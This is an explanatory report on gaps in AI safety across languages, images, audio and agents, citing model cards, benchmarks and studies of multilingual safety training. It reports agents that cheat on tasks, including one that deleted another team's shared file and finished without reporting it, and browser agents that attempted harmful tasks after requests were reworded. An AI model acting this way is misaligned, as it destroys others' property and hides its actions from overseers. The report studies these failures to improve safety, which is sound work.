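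The first row implies that 2.5 Flash had an image violation rate of at least 12.9%. If the test had stayed the same, every later model in the table would still have a rate of 10.6% or more. So either Google changed the test, or several models in succession failed it equally often, which would be strange unless the test is very small. Google warns that it keeps revising its tests and that scores from different cards aren't directly comparable. If the test did change, the rate may have reached zero, in which case these models may now be safer with pictures than with text. Publishing one actual rate per test would remove most of this uncertainty, and Google must already have those rates to calculate the changes.

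In the last row, Gemini 3.8 Flash was slightly safer than its predecessor on the main text test but 5.4 points worse on the multilingual one, which undid nearly all of the improvement from two releases earlier. An update can evidently make a model less safe in other languages without lowering its main text score. Developers who test each language only once would miss such a loss in later versions.

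All the models in the table accept audio and video, but their model cards give no safety score for either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), on a model for spoken conversation, reports a score of 95.9% on a test of reasoning about recordings. It lists the kinds of safety tests that Google ran but gives no results for harmful spoken requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), on a model that makes and edits video, describes filters and a hidden watermark but gives no safety scores. Developers can postpone the cost of making a feature safe by restricting it, as Google did with the model's ability to change what people say in a video while it worked out how to offer that feature safely.

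The table describes the generation of Google models before Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated October 2026 in Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*.

### Safety training with and without pictures

If text safety training carried over fully to pictures, developers wouldn't need to buy much image data. Two experiments from 2024 reached different conclusions about how much developers need.

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that training a model to answer questions about pictures could weaken some of the safety behavior it had learned from text. The picture data also contained some harmful material. They built a dataset called VLGuard with 2,000 training images and about 3,000 instructions. Some images were harmful, and each harmless image came with both a safe and an unsafe instruction, so the model couldn't learn to judge safety by the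 picture alone.

Developers can mix VLGuard into a model's image training or use it afterwards to repair a finished model. Both methods taught models to refuse unsafe instructions with little or no loss of usefulness, and in many cases the success rate of the attacks tested fell close to zero. Adding VLGuard also takes little extra computing. LLaVA-1.5's image training used about 665,000 examples, so VLGuard would lengthen that stage by less than 0.5%. At the $4.20 per image example assumed in the 50-language budget, writing and checking a dataset of this size would cost about $12,600.

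Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tried to make models safer without using image data. They reasoned that the language model processes all inputs in the same internal space, so a change made with text might also affect how it handles pictures. Using only text, they applied unlearning, which trains a model to make harmful answers less probable while keeping its answers to ordinary questions about the same. Across six datasets, the share of attacks that succeeded fell below 8%, and in some cases to nearly 2%, whether or not the attacks included pictures. Adding image data to the training brought no further benefit and took up to six times as much computing.

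Text-only training could lower the cost of safety data for models that take images, but Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a weakness in the evidence for it in *VLSBench*. In many image safety tests, the typed question already reveals the harm. If someone sends a picture of a weapon and asks how to build "this weapon", a model could refuse without looking at the picture. They built a test of more than 2,000 image-question pairs in which the question does not reveal the harm. Text-only training worked well enough on the older kind of test, but training with pictures did better on the new one.

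The two results are compatible. Text training can carry over to pictures when the words make the danger plain, and those cases may be the most common. It works less well for the screenshot of the ex-wife's sign-in page, where the model has to combine what it sees with what it reads. A developer might therefore need image data mainly for cases like this. That could mean fewer examples, but each would cost more because someone has to invent a harmless sentence and a harmless picture that are dangerous together.

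In *Safety Mirage* (2025), Chen, Yao and colleagues found that models trained on small image datasets often reacted to superficial wording instead of the actual danger. Small changes to a question could turn a refusal into a harmful answer, and the models also refused harmless questions that happened to contain familiar warning signs. A near-zero failure rate on requests that resemble the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle different requests safely.

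Generated images make larger datasets affordable. According to its *ShieldGemma model card*, Google tested ShieldGemma 2, a guard model for images, on a synthetic dataset with about 500 examples per harm policy. At 10 cents each, 500 images would cost $50, though planning the set and checking the labels would cost more. Developers who use synthetic images also don't have to collect real photographs of violence, but these images may be easier for a model to classify than a blurred phone photo.

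The company that trains the model is the natural one to pay for most of this work, because a client that builds a shopping app can write instructions for the model but usually can't retrain the part that processes images.

### When a model acts instead of answering

Most refusal examples for chatbots end in text. An agent works through a long sequence of tool calls, web pages and files, and each step, such as opening a page or filling in a form, may look ordinary. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) reports that models which refused harmful instructions in chat did not reliably refuse them when controlling a web browser. After people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, and one built on o1-preview attempted 63.

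Those models are old now. Newer evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It contains 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how the models behave as agents, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, doing worst.

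One of the benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios set in 11 simulated workplaces and other environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Nobody had asked it to do anything harmful, so a test of refusals would have missed the problem.

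The next table sets the cheating rate beside the chance that a single adversarial attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, so models that are safer in conversation may also tend to behave better as agents. But three models are too few to establish that, and other results from Google's models suggest that the link is weak. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

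That last figure doesn't necessarily contradict the model's card, which recommends the model for "production-ready agents" and describes its safety as similar to that of the previous version. Google's published content-safety scores cover text, languages and images, but none of them measures whether an agent cheats, so a company choosing a model for an agent can't use them to assess this risk.

Producing training data for agents means building a working environment with files, tools and other people's property in it, rather than just writing a list of prompts. The developer also needs a check that detects damage as well as success. Most of the cost is fixed, because the developer can then run the environment many times, paying only for computing. Gray Swan pays people to search for failures. Its competitions have awarded more than $1 million in prizes and produced 8.5 million conversations,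 or about 12 cents in prize money per conversation, not counting the cost of running the competitions.

The developer is best placed to pay for examples that teach general lessons, such as leaving other people's files alone, because every client benefits from them. But only the client knows that a certain folder holds the payroll records, or that staff must approve refunds above a certain amount, so it would have to pay for examples about its own systems. The harm may also fall on someone else. In the storage scenario, a second team bears the loss, though it didn't choose the agent and may not know it exists.

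Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This protects the results, but it also means that a developer with a poor score can't train on the scenarios its model failed and has to pay for its own training scenarios instead.

### Customised products and developer interfaces

Many people use a model through another company's product. That company may only write instructions for the model, or it may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning could weaken the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 even when the new examples were harmless. A company that fine-tunes a model to write in its house style could therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

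The client would have to test the model again after fine-tuning, since the provider's results describe an earlier version. At the rates in the 50-language budget, one person would need about 17 hours to review 500 answers in one language and medium, which would cost $300. A bank could easily afford this, but a two-person company might not think to spend that much, especially if it doesn't know that harmless training can cause the problem. The provider could include such a test in its fine-tuning service and spread the cost of the prompts over all its clients.

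In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, the chat app's instructions cut harmful answers by about 60% but also increased needless refusals. Companies that use the model through a developer interface don't get these instructions and must write their own to have a similar safeguard. Doing so requires no new training data, so a company without the safeguard may lack knowledge more than money.

Clients can also install a guard model themselves. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* accepts a prompt, an image and an answer, and labels each exchange as safe or unsafe. NVIDIA built it by training a small Google model on safety data that covers images and several languages. Because NVIDIA has already paid for the data, the client pays mainly for computing and for testing the guard on its own users' requests.

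Elections test whether different products give people the same protection. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on tests of seven chatbots, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the American midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

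Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web version. If so, the missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. But if Anthropic's election safeguards exist only in its own app, a local newspaper that builds a voting assistant on Claude may not have them, and its readers have no way to tell.

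Other evidence suggests that chatbots often answer election questions incorrectly. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. The institute judged that 12% could mislead people in a way that affected their ability to vote. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, the day after the polls closed.

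Training examples are a poor remedy for this kind of error because deadlines and polling places change after a model has finished training. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT instead draws on a live source that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local election officials. OpenAI offers this information in several languages but has built it into ChatGPT, so a company that calls an OpenAI model from its own app would presumably have to arrange and pay for a similar source. So would a developer that wanted to cover another country's elections, and in some countries nobody compiles the information.

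## Is cost the cause of the gaps?

Wide safety gaps are most common in low-resource languages, where developers also have the least to gain from buying safety data. Cost may be the reason, but a shortage of text could produce a similar pattern. If cost is the main cause, we would expect developers to put more effort into languages with large markets and cheap data. We would also expect gaps to be widest where data costs the most relative to the size of the market, and to narrow as data becomes cheaper.

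### What researchers study

Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers that mentioned safety, from the main language-processing conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and discarded the 28% that were not about the safety of language models. English-only papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, and papers that covered any other language from 1 to 35. Yong and colleagues conclude that the gap is widening, which is true in absolute numbers, but the share of papers covering another language moved between 14% and 27% with no clear trend.

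Chinese had the second most papers, about a tenth as many as English. Afrikaans appeared in a single paper, which covered about 30 languages. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

Lucas and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their review of 207 studies, of which 189 (91.3%) were English-only or English-dominant. They expect that teams "will rationally underinvest in the long tail" of small languages unless multilingual safety becomes a core requirement. They infer this from incentives, since the review contains no company budgets.

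Counts of papers are a weak guide to what companies spend, because a company can buy a great deal of Hindi safety data without writing a paper about it. University researchers don't sell models, and they have their own reasons to choose English, such as existing benchmarks and earlier results to compare with. Chinese has a huge market and plenty of people who could write or check examples, so cost can't easily explain why it gets a tenth of the attention. Lucas and colleagues searched only English-language publications, which leaves out research published in Chinese.

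### What Facebook spent

AI developers don't publish their safety spending by language. The best record from a similar business is a set of internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. Facebook offered its service in more than 100 languages and had to find hate speech and false claims in all of them. It relied on human reviewers and on classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to detect a type of content. Both cost money to set up in each new language.

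A Facebook employee wrote in August 2019 that hate speech was the company's most expensive moderation problem. Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down* attributes the expense to the need to "staff queues with local language speakers all over the world". The English-speaking market accounted for 37.69% of the spending on hate speech.

Work on misinformation was much more concentrated. TIME's *The 5 Most Important Revelations From the ‘Facebook Papers’* reports that 87% of the budget for time spent classifying it went to the United States, although North Americans made up 10% of daily users. Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, puts the total time at 3.2 million hours in 2020. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) gives the American share as 84%. Haugen has also described the 87% as going to English speakers, which is a different claim because many of them live outside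 the United States.

Three-quarters of Facebook's spending on hate speech was reactive, which may be why the company spread that money more widely than its spending on false claims. Users send reports in every language and somebody has to read them, whereas a company can choose where to look for false claims.

Facebook spent 87% of its misinformation time on North America, which had 10% of its users. That is about 60 times as much time per user as it spent elsewhere. Revenue could explain only part of that gap, because even if half of the company's revenue had come from North America, each user there would have brought in only nine times as much revenue as a user elsewhere. The 2020 US presidential election and close scrutiny from American politicians and journalists may also have contributed.

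The price of labour doesn't explain the pattern either. The employee's 2019 report singled out the cost of reviewing American English when suggesting that Facebook do the same work more cheaply. Reviewing English therefore probably cost more than reviewing most other languages, and Facebook still spent the most on it.

Platformer's *The tier list* describes how Facebook ranked countries for election protection at the end of 2019. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, and Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy were in the second. Another 22 countries were in the third tier, and in the rest of the world Facebook would act only when moderators escalated a problem. Iran's government blocks Facebook, so advertising revenue can't explain Iran's ranking.

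A high rank didn't guarantee good tools. India had 340 million Facebook users, but an internal study found that much of the harmful content there went unflagged because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don’t match demographic realities* found that the neglected languages didn't always have few speakers or a small Facebook market share. This is evidence against a link between neglect and the number of users, but neglect could still be linked to revenue, because advertisers may have paid little to reach Hindi speakers.

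Some of the missing work would have cost almost nothing. According to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, by January 2021 Facebook had translated only a few of its categories for reporting hate speech into Pashto, a major language of Afghanistan. Academic projects have paid 50 cents for a safety prompt. At that rate, translating a menu of 20 categories would cost $10. Checking the translation and updating the software would cost more, but still very little for a company with an annual profit of $29 billion. Probably nobody with the authority to order the work had made it a priority.

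In Facebook's defense, a spokesperson told CNN that 15,000 people reviewed content in more than 70 languages, that the company had invested $13 billion in safety since 2016, and that most of its fact-checking partners were outside the United States. Facebook also denied that the 2019 report called for budget cuts and said its teams spent more hours on hate speech every year. Miranda Sissons, its director of human rights policy, told Platformer that its way of ranking countries followed United Nations guidance on weighing the scale and severity of harm.

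These replies describe the size of the effort more than its distribution. When Newslaundry (2021) asked how much Facebook spent each year on reviewing hate speech, Facebook didn't answer. Sen. Warner's office (2023) criticised the company for having no native-speaking reviewers in dozens of languages it officially offered.

Facebook's effort followed the American market, but politics and the risk of violence also shaped it, and the company left some cheap work undone. AI developers may behave differently because they can rely more on transfer between languages. A model can become fairly safe in a language its developer has bought no data for, whereas a reviewer who reads only English can't judge a post in Oromo.

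### Gaps, prices and time

The price of data does not seem to largely determine the gaps, because developers facing similar prices can leave different gaps in the same language. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, GPT-4o mini was much less safe in Yoruba than in English, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was not, even though Yoruba safety data should cost OpenAI and Google about the same.

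In Nigerian Pidgin, Gemini's rate was almost the same as in English, but Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B were each 15 percentage points worse. Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English and has tens of millions of speakers, so it should be one of the cheaper African languages to cover. Revenue may explain some of the difference between developers, because Meta and Alibaba let anyone download these two models and may earn little from Nigerians who use them.

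Revenue is a less convincing explanation for the safety gap in Voxtral, a speech model from the French company Mistral. *RedVox* found that Voxtral's unsafe response rate reached 28% in French and Spanish, about 15 points higher than in English. France is Mistral's home market, and the company is very unlikely to have trouble finding French speakers.

English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, most of them versions of Grok. A simple cost explanation fits these models even worse, because English data is easy to get and serves the largest market, which should make English the safest language. A developer may have wanted its model to refuse less and trained it mainly on English examples of doing so, which would have weakened its refusals more in English than in Bengali. The model may also refuse Bengali requests because it only partly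 parses them.

The economic model leaves out the first possibility because it assumes that more data always reduces accidents. Price and market size can affect how many examples a developer buys, but the developer's policy determines what a model learns from them. A developer that spends heavily on English data can therefore make its model more permissive in English.

It is also hard to tell from past models whether gaps narrow as data gets cheaper. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* compares GPT-4's 79% failure rate in 2023 with 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B in five languages other than English, and attributes the lower rate to two more years of multilingual safety training. But the two figures come from different models, requests, languages and ways of counting failures. Models also became much better at those languages in the meantime, which could have reduced the gap without any new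 safety data.

In experiments, training on cheap data has lowered unsafe response rates. These results show that more data would have helped, but not that its price had stopped developers from buying it.

### When a model knows too little of the language

The main rival explanation is that safety data can't work well in a language the model handles poorly. A safety example trains a model to refuse requests with a dangerous meaning. If the model can't interpret an Igbo sentence, training may link refusal only to that sentence's exact words, so the model may not refuse a harmful request worded differently. A reward model has the same problem, since it can't score an answer it can't interpret.

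Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tested this idea on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They machine-translated a standard English preference dataset so that every language had the same examples. They trained the model on supervised examples, either alone or with added training using a reward model. They then tested it in five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian.

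The table gives the share of relevant answers that were harmful. The last row shows Meta's own safety-trained version of the model.

| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Supervised examples and a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

There was almost no gap before safety training. The supervised examples lowered the rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages but by only 10 in the low-resource ones, so the same data created a gap of 13 points. In another test, Shen and colleagues trained the model on one language at a time. High-resource data improved safety in high-resource languages, but low-resource data brought no benefit even in low-resource languages.

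Adding the reward model made the results worse in both groups of languages. Shen and colleagues found that the model scored the better of two answers higher 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, while guessing would give 50%. Extra training examples meant to improve its accuracy raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%.

If safety data in a language has no effect, it isn't worth buying at any price. In the economic model, *β*, which measures how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates, would be close to zero. A developer would then have to improve the language model's general command of the language first. This could also be expensive, so cost might still be the ultimate cause of the gap, but cheaper safety examples wouldn't help.

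*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also supports this explanation. It found that safety training carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. That pattern makes sense if transfer depends on how a model represents the languages, and it has little to do with what data costs.

*All Languages Matter* (2023) reports that, of two older models, Vicuna was safer than Llama-2-Chat in English but less safe in other languages, and attributes this to Vicuna's weaker underlying model. The scores that Yong and colleagues reprint from this work are less clear. Vicuna is ahead in English, Chinese, French, Russian, German and Spanish, and Llama-2-Chat is ahead only in Hindi and Japanese. But Vicuna's harmlessness score falls from 94.0 in English to 36.8 in Hindi and 18.4 in Bengali, so the explanation may hold for languages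 that its underlying model had learned badly.

Lucas and colleagues treat Shen's reward-model result as evidence that a pre-training bottleneck makes later safety training "structurally ineffective" in low-resource languages. The experiment doesn't justify such a strong conclusion. Each language had the same number of examples, but their quality probably varied, because machine translation tends to be worse in low-resource languages. If a bad translation obscures the difference between a good answer and a harmful one, even a reward model with perfect command of the language would have difficulty distinguishing them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the noise from translation and say they couldn't afford high-quality human evaluation.

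Their test of extra general training is also inconclusive. They applied the same supervised examples to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual training. The share of harmful responses fell by 2.4 points in both groups of languages, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. If a lack of training text were the whole problem, extra text should have helped the low-resource languages more. But ALMA probably saw little Hausa or Igbo, so the test may have been too weak to show an effect.

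Meta's version is stronger evidence against a hard limit. Its training lowered the share of harmful responses in low-resource languages by 23 points, more than twice as much as the translated examples did. Meta didn't disclose which languages its safety data covered, but it probably bought little in Kamba. So a model can become considerably safer in a language it knows poorly, apparently through transfer from other languages.

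In these tests, only about 38% of answers in high-resource languages and 28% in low-resource ones were relevant to the request after the supervised training. Multiplying these figures by the harmful shares gives roughly 22 harmful answers per 100 requests in high-resource languages and 20 in low-resource ones. The two groups differed mainly in refusals, with about 16 per 100 requests in the first and 8 in the second. A stronger model that answered most requests relevantly could have a very different gap.

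### The refusal signal in four African languages

A model might instead understand a harmful request but not have learned to refuse it in that language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this inside small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful requests, then rewrote them to suit local life.

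As a model reads a request, it represents it at each step as a vector. Oppong and colleagues averaged the vectors for harmful English requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, *r*, is the direction in which harmful English requests differ, and earlier research had linked that direction to refusals. They calculated the same difference, *t*, in each African language and measured how much of the English signal it kept:

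retained signal = 100% × (r·t) / (r·r)

Suppose *r* is (10, 0) and *t* is (0.8, 6). The retained signal is 8/100, or 8%. Because *t* is far from zero, the model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the second language, but almost entirely along a direction that has little to do with English refusals.

The main results cover three models in four languages. With the corrected translations, 11 of the 12 combinations kept less than 10% of the English signal, and six of those 11 were slightly negative. The other combination, Llama in Swahili, kept 27%. The results for the localised requests were similar.

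Oppong and colleagues argue that the models recognised the harmful meaning without connecting it to a refusal. Translated and localised requests shifted the models' vectors in nearly the same direction, with similarities between 0.95 and 0.996, where 1 means identical. Mistral also answered one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had clearly understood that request.

If this is right, the models lack safety training, and refusal examples in Swahili could supply the missing connection. Oppong and colleagues say that developers of models this small don't explicitly train them for safety in African languages. The gap would then exist because nobody bought the data. That fits the cost explanation, but the same gap would exist if developers were indifferent.

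The high similarity is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. The translated and localised requests cover the same topics, and the researchers subtracted the same harmless average from both. A model that reacted only to a few familiar words could also produce similar directions. Native speakers who read the models' answers judged that the models generally understood Twi and Amharic poorly. Amharic text also often broke into so many tokens that the vectors may be distorted.

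The study also covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Among models of this size, Oppong and colleagues found no comparison language with both a moderate amount of text and proper safety training. Without one, they can't show that safety training would restore the signal. They didn't alter the vectors to see whether refusals changed, so their evidence is a correlation.

Neither explanation predicts all the results. Twi kept more of the English signal than Hausa in all three models, although it almost certainly has less text online. Oppong and colleagues also tested AfriqueQwen, a model adapted to African languages. It understood Hausa and Swahili relatively well but often answered harmful requests directly, even in English. More text in a language can apparently improve a model's comprehension without making it safer.

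Shen's and Oppong's findings may both be right, for different languages. In Twi, these small models may understand too little for safety data to help much, while in Swahili some of them understand enough to give real help with a harmful request. As models improve, more languages should become like Swahili, where missing safety training matters more than missing text.

### Translation, local harms and expertise

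Errors in the tests can create a gap where none exists. The Yoruba result for Llama 3.1 8B in *A Translational Note* depends mostly on six answers judged unsafe, out of 25 requests that came with background text, and no Yoruba speaker checked those judgments. On the other 50 requests, the unsafe response rate was 2%. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, translation quality had little to do with how much harder individual requests became, so bad translations are unlikely to account for most of the larger gaps.

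Some harms also depend on local meanings that English data doesn't teach. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which people in South-East Asia use as an insult for Asians who have adopted Western values. A model could know both English and Malay well and still miss the insult. Neuwinger and colleagues argue that such cases depend on how much a model knows about a culture, so better transfer from English won't solve them. But local meanings can't explain most of the measured gaps, in which a model refuses a request in English but answers a faithful translation of it. They are more likely to cause harm that translated tests never detect.

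A shortage of experts is partly due to cost, but money doesn't fix it quickly. Neuwinger and colleagues describe recruiting native speakers for sensitive work as slow as well as expensive, which is a problem when developers release new models every few months. Facebook had the money, but by December 2020 it had placed language experts in only six of ten countries in one priority tier and in none of the countries in the next. According to an internal note, building hate speech classifiers and improving enforcement in a new priority country usually took a year.

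Developers may also work harder to prevent harms that could cost them money. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that in the joint tests by government institutes, safeguards held up best against violations of intellectual property, for which rights holders can sue. But this result could also reflect the models' limited abilities, since a model that can't recite a song in Telugu will pass a copyright test in Telugu whatever its safety training. *A Translational Note* left copyright requests out of its results because they measured the model's ability rather than its safety.

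### Comparing the causes

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| High price of safety data | Native speakers are slow and expensive to recruit | Developers facing similar prices leave different gaps |
| Small market | Facebook concentrated its work on misinformation in the United States | Voxtral is less safe in French than in English |
| Too little general text | Shen's reward model was no better than chance in low-resource languages | Mistral gave a fluent harmful answer in Swahili |
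| Faulty tests | Some mistranslated requests produced extreme results | Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation between requests |
| Developer's priorities | Grok is least safe in English, and Facebook left cheap work undone | Developers rarely disclose their aims, so this is hard to test |

Several of these causes can act together. With too little training text in a language, a model works worse in that language, so fewer people use it there and the developer has less reason to buy safety data. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, argues in a commentary for the policy institute CEPA that market forces are unlikely to correct this, because competition draws money towards a few models that work best in dominant languages.

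For languages that models already write well, missing safety training is probably the most common direct cause of the remaining gaps. Small markets and low priority seem to explain its absence better than the price of each example does. For the smallest languages, a lack of general training text may limit what safety data can achieve. This judgment relies heavily on evidence from small open models and one social media company, so it could be wrong about the leading AI developers.

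### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate the effects of training text and safety data by varying each while holding the other fixed. Comparing Hausa with French, as Shen and colleagues' design does, brings in differences in translation quality, tokenizers and culture. Studying one language would avoid these differences. Researchers could train several copies of a model that differ only in how much French text they see, with one copy seeing no more French than a typical model sees of Hausa. Half of the copies would then receive 10,000 French safety examples written by native speakers, and all of them would receive the same English safety examples.

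The invented unsafe response rates below show what three possible causes would look like.

| French text | French safety examples | Safety data is the problem | Text is the problem | Safety data needs enough text to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Little | 10,000 | 5% | 30% | 28% |
| Plenty | None | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| Plenty | 10,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the last column, the same safety examples lower the rate by 2 points when the model has seen little French and by 20 when it has seen plenty. If real models behaved that way, a developer would have to pay for both general French data and safety examples to close the gap, and buying only safety examples would waste most of the money.

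The researchers would also need to test comprehension and over-refusal, and French speakers should grade the answers. The experiment would be expensive to run on a leading model because it requires repeating the general training, but the researchers could run it on a series of smaller models to see whether the pattern changes with size.

This experiment couldn't show why companies don't buy safety data that works, but the release of a free dataset might. Neuwinger and colleagues' public collection has test requests in 60 languages and training data in 44 of them. If developers had held back because of the price, models released after October 2026 should improve more in those 44 languages than in the other 16. Researchers would have to allow for earlier trends, because the 44 probably include more of the languages in which models were already improving. They would also need to know which developers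 had used the data, because a developer that ignored it would have some reason other than the price of examples.

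## Cheaper ways to extend safety training

Neuwinger and colleagues' free dataset could cover so many languages because AI models did nearly all the work of making it. But AI-written examples do little to reduce the fixed cost of each language. Researchers have also looked for ways to use fewer examples in each new language, edit a model without retraining it, or screen its messages without changing the model.

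### Filling in templates

Models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so Neuwinger and colleagues first have a model replace the harmful words with a labelled blank. The request about the ex-wife's email might become "How do I get into [account]?", which is safe to translate into Javanese. A model then fills the blank in Javanese, once with a harmful phrase and once with a harmless one such as "my own locked email". It fills some blanks with local names from an AI-written "cultural card" that lists groups, institutions and events. Other models check the results.

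Each template has two paraphrases, and each of the three versions gets up to five harmful fillings, so one English request can produce 15 harmful examples per language. This turned 2,500 requests into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, though all of them are variations on the original English requests.

The researchers first trained small open models on a mix of refusals, harmless answers and general data, then on preference pairs drawn from each model's own answers. The table gives results before and after both steps.

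| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |

Safety improved almost as much in languages not in the training data. The drop in maths performance is a serious alignment tax, though the researchers think better general data in the training mix might reduce it.

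The same template process produced the training data and the tests in the table, but from different English requests. On an outside test of toxic language, Llama's score got slightly worse, rising from 4.4 to 6.1 (lower is better). Some of the improvement in the table may therefore come from training on the templates.

### Translated data and local data

In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) started with an English safety dataset and trained a guard model in nine languages. One model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture, and a second rewrote them for the target culture, still in English. Four models then relabelled each rewritten example, and the researchers kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label. They used Google Translate to translate the English examples into the target languages. Finally, they translated each example back into English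 and discarded it if its safety label had changed.

Lemofouet and colleagues write in their review that native speakers validated this data, but Joshi and colleagues themselves describe a process that needs no human input beyond a manual check of a small subset. The method is therefore cheaper than the review's description implies, but also less well checked.

The researchers measured the guard models by F1, which combines the share of harmful messages a model flags with the share of flagged messages that are actually harmful. A model that flags 80% of harmful messages and is right about 90% of the messages it flags scores about 85.

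| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English only | 64.2 |
| Plain translation | 81.7 |
| Cultural rewriting added | 82.8 |
| Synthetic adversarial examples added | 83.1 |
| Stricter filtering added | 84.2 |

Plain translation accounts for 17.5 of the 20 points gained, and cultural rewriting for about one. The tests may understate the benefit of the rewriting because several consist largely of translated English prompts. The rewriting was also sometimes superficial, and in some cases the model returned the text unchanged.

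A developer could apparently pay for training data in only a few languages and lose little performance. Joshi and colleagues trained versions of the guard model on two to 12 languages and tested each version in 17. On one set of prompts, F1 rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, but only to 85.3 with 12. However, the 17 were languages such as Dutch, Korean and Finnish, which have plenty of text online, so the result may not hold for Hausa or Wolof.

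Filtering can also reduce the amount of data needed. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of Hindi in which a large model translated preference data while leaving code, formulas and web links intact. After filtering, 40,000 examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. If native speakers corrected each example for 50 cents, the smaller set would cost $20,000 instead of $100,000. Since the data included code and formulas, much of it was probably training general helpfulness, so the ratio could differ for safety data.

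Adding plainly translated training data made LionGuard 2, a guard model for Singapore, perform worse. People in Singapore often write Singlish, which mixes English with words and grammar from Malay, Chinese languages and Tamil, and a translation program is unlikely to produce it. LionGuard 2 used local data and local categories of harm, and it beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks.

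The two results don't necessarily conflict. Joshi and colleagues found that translated data helped a great deal compared with having no data in the language. The Singapore team already had local data, and translations may have diluted it. A developer with no local data should probably translate first, then stop adding translations once it has enough local examples.

Training on AI-written answers can also make models easier to attack. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained open models to copy refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, the success rate of attacks on the trained models rose by up to 16.6 percentage points, because the models learned the wrong behavior from ambiguous refusals. Filtering out those refusals made the increase smaller.

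### Using English behaviour as the target

Training on preference pairs normally requires good pairs in every language, and machine translation is worst in the languages that need them most. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, reduce this problem by using the model's own behaviour in English as the target. For a request *x*, a safe answer *s* and an unsafe answer *u*, they calculate how strongly the model favours the safe answer:

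G = (1/|s|) log π(s | x) − (1/|u|) log π(u | x)

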